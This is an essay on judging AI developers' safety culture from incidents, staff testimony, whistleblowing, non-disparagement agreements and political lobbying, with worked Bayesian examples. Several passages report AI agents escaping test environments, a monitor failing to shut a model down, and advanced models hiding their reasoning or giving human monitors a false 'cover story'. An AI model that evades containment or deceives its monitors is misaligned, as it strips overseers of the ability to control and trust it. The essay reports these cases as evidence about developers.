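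Meta's explanation could be true, because reviewers can easily miss a few bad examples in 200 pages. But it wouldn't clear the company's safety culture. If the reviewers read the examples and accepted them, their judgement was poor, and if they approved the document without reading it properly, the approval was a formality. Records of the review, including any objections, would show which happened.

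This is strong evidence about how Meta approved one set of rules, but weaker evidence about its other safety work. Tests of whether its models could help someone with biological weapons, for example, may involve different people and procedures.

### Two ways to misread incidents

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when luck determined that result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an accident that caused anyone to miss a day of work. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died.

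Suppose a careful AI developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident in any year and a careless one has a 30% chance. A year without an incident lowers the odds that a developer is careless by only about 22% (a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78), while an incident triples those odds.

But this assumes the two developers do equally risky work. If the careful one runs three times as many dangerous tests, its chance of at least one incident rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and an incident then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A developer that has more capable models and runs more agents will tend to have more accidents, even if it takes more care with each model and agent.

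The other error is to treat more reported incidents as proof of a worse culture, when staff may just be reporting a larger share of them. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or losing a bonus. Suppose one company has 30 incidents and its staff report 90% of them, while another has 60 and its staff report 30%. The first company will record 27 incidents and the second only 18, so the second will look safer despite having twice as many incidents.

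Severity can help outsiders tell whether a rise in reported incidents reflects better reporting or worse safety, because serious incidents are harder to hide than minor ones. If a company's reports of minor problems rise while serious incidents stay level or fall, its staff have probably become more willing to speak up. If both rise, and the amount of risky work the company does hasn't grown much, its safety has probably got worse.

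### Weak culture or hard problem?

A developer can fail because it was careless or because nobody yet knows how to prevent the failure. These observations would help tell the two apart.

| Question | Points to a weak culture | Points to a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone see it coming? | Staff warned of it, and managers ignored or lost the warning | Outside experts were surprised too |
| Was there a known remedy? | The company skipped a cheap, standard precaution | No tested method would have prevented it |
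| Did similar companies avoid it? | Yes, while doing equally risky work | No, even the careful ones had the same failure |
| What happened to the schedule? | The launch date stayed fixed whatever the tests found | The date moved when the results were unclear |
| Who found the failure? | Outsiders, although the company had the records | The company's own checks, soon afterwards |
| What happened to the person who raised it? | They lost pay, duties or influence | They got an answer, and kept their job and standing |
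| Did it happen again? | The same failure recurred after the company promised a fix | Later failures had different causes |
| Do staff know the rules? | They can't say who is able to stop a test or launch | They can name the person and a recent example |

Some failures will have two causes: the difficulty of the technical problem and weaknesses in the developer's own practices. The 2026 escapes from test environments are an example. OpenAI and Anthropic both had them, which suggests that containing capable agents is hard. But OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the test continue, which points to a weakness in the company's practices. To judge how serious that weakness was, an investigator would need to know what the staff on call saw, what their instructions were, and whether they thought anyone would blame them for stopping the test.

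## How much do the words and the silence of staff prove?

Employees know things about a developer's culture that its published policies leave out, such as whether anyone has ever dared to stop a test. The panel that reviewed Boeing chose whom to interview, so it also heard from people who had no complaint. But the public mostly hears from AI developers' staff when they resign in protest, lose their jobs or talk to a reporter.

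Staff usually mix what they saw with what they think of it and what they expect to happen. "My team didn't get the chips it asked for" is an observation, "the company is careless" is a judgement, and "AI could kill everyone" is a forecast. Working at a developer puts someone in a much better position than outsiders to observe, and a somewhat better position to judge. It helps little with forecasting, because nobody has yet seen a system much smarter than people.

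### What could each witness see?

Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment team, so he knew how the company was treating it in May 2024. When he said the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, he was reporting what he had seen, and the people who spoke to Fortune about the 20% pledge described the same shortage in more detail. His complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products" was a judgement about the whole company, including parts he didn't run. Sam Altman replied on X, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it. His reply partly concedes Leike's criticism, but it is also an easy way to part politely from a respected colleague.

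David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

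Robinson's most checkable claim is that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. It appears in a Chinese technology site's account of his essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). OpenAI could answer it by naming such people and saying when they joined. Robinson also cited two failures of OpenAI's controls, the Hugging Face breach and a later case in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't shut a model down as designed. OpenAI had already reported both, so neither is new information, although his opinion of them is better informed than most. He was criticising a process he had helped to run, so anyone who relies on his criticism should check whether the safety reports he oversaw expressed the same doubts.

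Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He could therefore compare the two developers, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He was describing what thousands of people think, and he can have known only some of them.

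Coxon also told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). That is a general argument about how pressure affects companies. A specific test that Anthropic skipped, with the date and the model's name, would be much stronger evidence. The Straits Times reported that he was due to appear in October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, at a New York City Council hearing where members could ask him for such an example (2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*).

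Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's posts, which had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). A larger audience means a mistake would do more damage, but it doesn't make Coxon any more or less likely to be right.

### What did Coxon's colleagues endorse?

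Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed part of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied, "Jacob is correct here", and said that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

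Nolan quotes neither man as agreeing that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly or cutting corners. But Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarized Hubinger's reply as saying that Coxon was correct, which a reader could take as support for everything Coxon had written.

Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is the most valuable testimony in the exchange. He leads the work, so he would know whether a plan exists. He also spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the company could have refuted him by producing a plan. But the statement is at least as much evidence that the problem is hard as that the safety culture is poor, since even the most careful company might not have a plan. It is also modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, because it suggests that senior staff there can embarrass the company in public.

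The extinction forecasts are weak evidence about any particular company. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. So Hubinger's figure is fairly ordinary for his field, and someone who believes it could work for a careful developer or a careless one. The forecast does make it harder to justify building the technology at all, but that is a moral argument, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

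### Are two dozen sources two dozen observations?

Mills's November 2026 report for Axios relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of their claims were observations about unreleased models, which they said were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a false "cover story". They also said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

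An OpenAI spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when that was costly. As a recent example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of a model's training to improve security.

Even if there were exactly 24 sources, they wouldn't be 24 independent observations, and neither were the 200 behind the OpenAI Files. Most of the 24 probably read the same internal reports and never ran the tests themselves. One source may also introduce a reporter to the next, usually a friend who shares their worries. Readers can't tell how many of the 24 supported each claim. For example, twenty might have said the models were hard to contain, and only three that executives were out of touch.

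Statisticians have a formula for this problem. Suppose each of n people estimates the same quantity, such as the chance that a model would escape its controls, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If the correlation among the 24 people is 0.2, they provide as much evidence as about 4.3 independent sources. If it is 0.5, they provide as much as about 1.9. Nobody knows the true correlation among Mills's sources, but it could easily be as high as 0.5 among people who work together and read the same documents.

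The number of sources is also weak evidence of how common their opinion is. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). If 1% of them had lost confidence that the company could release its models safely, that would be 53 people, more than twice as many as a reporter needed.

A signed petition is better evidence of how many staff share a concern, because anyone can count the names. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But they wanted the means to slow the whole industry, so someone could sign without thinking their own employer was careless.

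In Mills's report, the claim that the models are hard to contain therefore deserves more trust than the claim that executives would put profits first. Both companies have disclosed escapes from their test environments, so the claim about containment barely depends on anonymous sources, while the claim about executives depends on them almost entirely.

### What did the speakers stand to gain or lose?

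Coxon told Mills that he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. He could have kept quiet and waited for the company to sell shares to the public, which it did two months later. At that point its employees held a reported $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, although a few people probably hold far more than the rest.

A sacrifice like this is good evidence of sincerity, because few people would make it to spread a story they thought was false. But it can't show that the speaker is right, since a sincere person may have misread a meeting or be badly wrong about the future.

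Many readers apply the same test to people who haven't made such a sacrifice. When Robinson's essay appeared, some demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold, according to 爱范儿. Others replied that accusing critics of hypocrisy only silences more of them, since people without money often can't afford to speak, and that being rich enough to speak doesn't make someone wrong.

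It would help if former employees disclosed whether they still own shares in the company they criticize, because only those who do would lose money if the criticism hurt the company. But wealth gained before speaking is a poor reason to disbelieve what someone observed, since it mostly explains why they spoke now and not two years earlier.

Some commenters suspected that the warnings were marketing, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Marketing could explain an executive's speech about how capable the next model will be, but it is a much less plausible explanation for Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan to control such a model.

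A new job at a rival can also give someone a motive to criticise their old employer. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of his resignation posts, and he may already have been negotiating with it when he wrote them. This is a reason to discount his general judgement of OpenAI somewhat, but it matters less for his remark about computing power, which other people supported. Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, so loyalty to one of them can't explain what he wrote.

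The people who stay and defend a company also have a financial interest in it, which at Anthropic is worth 232 billion dollars. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, asked what sudden wealth would do to the company's workforce. If many people leave during 2027 because they no longer need a salary, the number of departures will be an even worse measure of safety than it is now.

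Who leaves and who speaks can distort the picture of staff opinion even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose 20 people on a safety team of 100 think their company is careless, and ten of them resign and say so in public. Of the other 80, eight leave for ordinary reasons and say nothing. Every public statement by a former member of the team is then critical, although four-fifths of the team disagreed. A staff survey taken after the departures could mislead in the opposite direction, because it would find only ten critics among 82 people, down from 20 among 100. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company losing allies from the safety movement that helped create it. If Anthropic's most worried employees also leave, opinion inside the company will become more favourable even if its conduct does not improve.

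A reporter could correct for much of this by contacting everyone who left a team in a given year, including those who left quietly, and publishing how many replied.

### What do studies of whistleblowers show?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposes corporate fraud, using 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

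In 82% of the cases where the study could name the employee who exposed the fraud, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties as a result. Part of the study's evidence that monetary rewards encourage whistleblowers comes from health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, but the gap suggests that employees elsewhere often know about a fraud and keep quiet.

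The study started from known frauds, so it can't show how many employees made false accusations. We would also need that number to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Whether employees' complaints predict trouble for a company depends on where they complain. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports that employees of American companies had made through internal hotlines and similar systems. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. An increase in reports of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies) went with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years. By contrast, Yuan Ji, Oded Rozenbaum and Kyle Welch (2017), in *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, found that companies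 with worse employee ratings on the website Glassdoor were more likely to face SEC fraud cases and shareholder lawsuits.

These findings are consistent if employees use a hotline when they expect someone to act, and complain publicly when they don't. They are only correlations, and well-run companies may simply encourage more reporting. Still, they suggest that a low number of reports to the anonymous hotline OpenAI set up in 2024 would be a worse sign than a high one. When a former employee complains publicly, it also helps to know whether they raised the issue internally first and what answer they got.

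### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. This non-disparagement agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares in the company's value that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later estimated how many safety staff OpenAI had lost, refused even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

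Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide power to cancel equity. His signature proves that he approved the documents but not that he had read the relevant clauses, because chief executives sign many documents prepared by lawyers. He was responsible for the clauses either way. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't enforce the agreements and released them from their promises.

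Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, which departing staff sign in return for a payment. This came out in July 2024, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew of such agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had recognised that their routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

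McCandlish also expressed regret that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka called this a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly prohibited any mention of the clause. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic, confirmed that his own agreement was "very explicit" about this. He had since moved to a competitor, Google DeepMind, but Anthropic could have produced the agreement if he was wrong.

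Nanda's account shows that at least one agreement was clear. McCandlish's sentence would still be literally true if others were vague, but misleading if most were as explicit as Nanda's. To call it a lie, an accuser would also need to know that McCandlish had seen the wording. Knowing how many agreements contained the explicit ban, and who had reviewed them before he replied, would settle both points.

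### What can we conclude from silence?

Suppose ten people at a developer would know if it had hidden a dangerous test result, and each is free to talk. If each has an 11% chance of going public, and they decide independently, all ten will stay silent about three times in ten. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1%, all ten will stay silent about nine times in ten.

To apply Bayes' rule, we also need the probability of silence when nothing is wrong. Suppose it is 95%, since someone occasionally makes a mistaken accusation, and suppose the probability that the company hid the result is 20% before we consider the silence.

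| | Staff are free to speak | Staff have signed agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong and nobody speaks | 20% × 30% = 6% | 20% × 90% = 18% |
| Nothing is wrong and nobody speaks | 80% × 95% = 76% | 80% × 95% = 76% |
| Probability that something is wrong, given silence | 6 / 82 = 7% | 18 / 94 = 19% |

Employees' silence cuts the probability of wrongdoing by almost two-thirds when they can speak freely, but barely changes it when they can't. An honest company therefore harms itself by using agreements that restrict what staff can say, because their silence can no longer help to clear it.

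Secret non-disparagement agreements mislead outsiders more than open ones do. An outsider who didn't know about OpenAI's agreements before May 2024 would have assumed that former staff were free to criticize the company, and so would have read too much into their silence and trusted the company too much. By hiding the agreements, a company can create a false belief without anyone making a false statement. The agreements themselves are only weak evidence that a company has something to hide, because many American employers put similar terms in severance contracts out of habit.

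Besides contracts, the fear of losing unvested shares, visas or friends may keep staff quiet. But elite AI researchers have enormous leverage over their employers because they are so scarce, and Curi describes company policies that let them criticise the industry freely on X. On 11 September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, and OpenAI fired him less than three weeks later.

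### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees who worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal named them as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the breach investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026) and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

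A week later, the three (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted an account of what the company had told them. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the posts.

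| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | His messages to METR, and the policies in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | The material he shared, and his managers' replies |
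| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident | Her requests to the IT department, and her message to the executive |

The letter accepts that Balesni shared material with outsiders and that Wang opened a sensitive email. But the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI's rules allowed these actions and whether they were the real reason for the dismissals. The letter says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", which would make it easy to break them in good faith. It also denies that any of the three gave The Information the story for its September article about models that are harder to monitor.

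OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI shared with NPR, that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued access for outside auditors. METR declined to comment.

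Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company hadn't disclosed enough. According to 爱范儿, he didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought it crucial to know what type of information the three had allegedly mishandled, because only that could show whether such a drastic and potentially damaging step was justified. Achiam is not a habitual critic of the company, and five months earlier he had testified in court that Altman had always been honest with him.

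OpenAI has reasonable grounds for saying little in public, because details could expose the information it wants to protect or further damage three people's reputations. It could still give each of them a written explanation and let them decide whether to publish it. Korbak said he had received nothing in writing.

Public criticism alone is a poor explanation for the dismissals, because hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July petition and the company fired three people. A more plausible accusation is that the three broke real rules, but OpenAI would have let a less troublesome employee off with a warning. The best test would be to compare them with other staff who had shared similar material or opened the wrong email. If OpenAI fired those people too, its explanation is credible, but if it only reminded them of the policy, Balesni's claim that the company used a pretext becomes much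 more likely.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made other employees more cautious. Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at OpenAI was now "left guessing where the line is". Suppose this caution raised the chance that staff would stay silent about a real problem from 30% to 60%. In the earlier example, the probability that something was wrong despite their silence would then be 14%, twice the figure for staff who feel free to speak.

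Some of them clearly kept talking, since Mills found sources for the Axios report the following month. But they spoke anonymously, while Korbak had complained under his own name in September.

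## Are AI developers open to political influence?

OpenAI's staff have argued with the company about politics as well as safety. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some of them promised a combined total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which competes with the super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had funded. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate that spending with candidates.

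"Political influence" can mean persuasion, which changes a decision through argument or information; pressure, which relies on threats; or exchange, which offers something in return. Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and a company may improve a bill by explaining how it would work in practice. Pressure and exchange are more serious. They are also harder to prove, because an accuser has to show why someone made a decision.

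### A ladder of evidence

The evidence for a charge of this kind usually falls on one of five rungs.

| Rung | Example | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact | A meeting, a donation or an investment | Officials meet most of the companies they regulate |
| 2. Shared position | The official and the company want the same rule | They already agreed |
| 3. Suspicious timing | A favour soon after a gift, or a retreat soon after a threat | Coincidence, or a common cause |
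| 4. Document showing motive | An email that gives the reason for a decision | The writer had other reasons, or didn't make the decision |
| 5. Proof of a bargain | Both sides' words link the gift to the favour | Very little |

For pressure, the top rung is proof that someone made a threat and that the company gave in because of it.

The second rung is weak evidence because donors choose politicians who already agree with them. Suppose an official would support a donor's position 90% of the time if the gift had bought that support, and 80% of the time if the donor had picked an ally. The official's support then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

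Timing is also weaker evidence of influence when the official makes many decisions. If an official makes 12 decisions a year that a donor would welcome, at random times, the chance that at least one comes in the month after the gift is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65%. If the official makes only one such decision a year, the chance is 8%. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Lever as "money in, regulations out". To judge that sequence, a reader would need to know how many other rules the administration dropped that year, including ones no donor had paid to oppose.

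### What counts as capture or corruption?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought scholars alleged capture too easily. By their test, an accuser must first say what the public interest required and be willing to defend that view. The accuser must then show that policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

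The first requirement causes most of the difficulty in AI policy, because people accuse the same company of opposite kinds of capture. Mikhail Samin accuses Anthropic of weakening safety bills. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it promoted rules that would hurt smaller companies. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, largely exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. Samin and Sacks disagree about what the public needs, so evidence of Anthropic's lobbying can't settle their dispute.

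American law defines corruption much more narrowly. The Supreme Court held in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) that Congress may limit political donations only to prevent an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one. A politician's gratitude to donors, or the better access they get, doesn't count as corruption. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Court overturned the conviction of a Virginia governor who had accepted more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman, because arranging meetings for someone is not by itself an official act. A donation can therefore be legal and still shift policy away from the public interest, so the lack of a prosecution is weak evidence that no such shift occurred.

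In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry could capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some issues and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. These counts show which channels the experts worried about, not how often capture had happened. The interviews took place before the AI industry's super PACs existed and before Donald Trump's second term, so they offer little evidence about the largest cases since then.

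### What do developers tell legislators?

American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not which side they take. The spending figures prove only that a company had contact with officials. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million, which covers all subjects, not only AI.

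It is more useful to compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in detail. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI had told them that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties. The final law didn't treat every general-purpose model as high-risk. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the law's aim.

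The paper doesn't contradict the testimony, since someone can sincerely want licences for future models and oppose strict rules for an existing one. It also can't show that OpenAI changed the law, because Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it dealt with the extreme risks that Altman and Amodei had both described in public. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and Jason Kwon wrote to its sponsor that the federal government should set the rules for such risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, responded that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. OpenAI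 said they had misrepresented its position.

Kwon's argument for federal rules has merit, since 50 different state laws would be a burden. But it also suits a company that expects Congress to do nothing. OpenAI could have shown it was sincere by supporting a federal bill with similar duties.

Anthropic took a middle position. Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 that the law should require tests and audits at set points during training. A year later Anthropic asked California to remove the state's power to penalise a developer before any disaster, arguing that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. By Samin's count, the legislature fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic wasn't certain, and the company never formally supported it.

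Anthropic published both letters, so anyone could see what it wanted, but the letters show a retreat from Amodei's testimony. Samin makes two charges that are more serious but rest on unnamed sources. He says Anthropic's leaders gave staff the impression that they supported the bill more than they did, and that the company's representatives privately told European officials they opposed making safety frameworks compulsory. Minutes of the meetings with those officials would be the best check on the second charge.

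The allegation about New York's RAISE Act concerns one sentence by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote in June 2025 that large fines for technical violations would be "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, so Clark's statement was at best badly misleading. He may have meant companies that are small compared with Google, or ones that might cross the threshold later, and nobody has produced evidence of what he knew. Clark said that Anthropic had not taken a position on the bill. The company welcomed an amended version when New York's governor signed it that December.

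OpenAI has also changed its approach. Curi reports that it backed a transparency bill in Illinois in 2026 and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers at the company say they helped bring about the change. OpenAI maintains that its technology is the main influence, but both could be true. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests that staff can limit what a developer offers to politicians.

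### What did the political money buy?

Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of groups that planned to spend $100 million helping politicians friendly to AI and opposing those it saw as holding the industry back. Its best-known backers were Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that they had given another $25 million by April 2026.

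Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the group said the couple would give the same amount again in 2026. In June, he told OpenAI's staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become a distraction for them. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. The Guardrails Alliance attributed his reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company. His message fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that he changed his mind about regulation. Stan notes that Brockman had said in May that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

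Brockman gave a separate $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. According to The Decoder, that was about a quarter of the $102 million the super PAC raised in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI stood to gain from Trump's plan to regulate AI federally instead of state by state. Brockman later told Wired that he saw his political giving as serving OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity.

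Brockman says he gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. That distinction matters legally, but it matters less to an official who wants to stay on good terms with OpenAI's president and knows that Brockman's wealth depends heavily on the company. Still, many supporters of the federal plan never gave Trump anything. To show that the gift was exchanged for a particular decision, an accuser would need a message connecting the two.

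The clearest effect of the money may be on politicians who never received any. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that he told The Intercept the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". One race can't show whether the money defeated him. But legislators in other states who are considering similar bills now know they could face heavy spending against them, which puts pressure on them even if no one makes a threat.

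The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. If the allegation is right, the public lacks even the weakest kind of evidence about some of the money, because it can't see who was in contact with whom.

The same suspicion applies to developers whose politics critics prefer. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group's policies could help the public and also burden Anthropic's rivals. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then took back $25 million. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then worked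 in his administration. Musk's other companies do so much business with the government that anything he gained for xAI would be very hard to isolate.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented case of political pressure on a developer began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the agencies' terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court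 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

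Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She relied mostly on what officials had written at the time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

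The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, because it could no longer trust the company not to alter its models secretly. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

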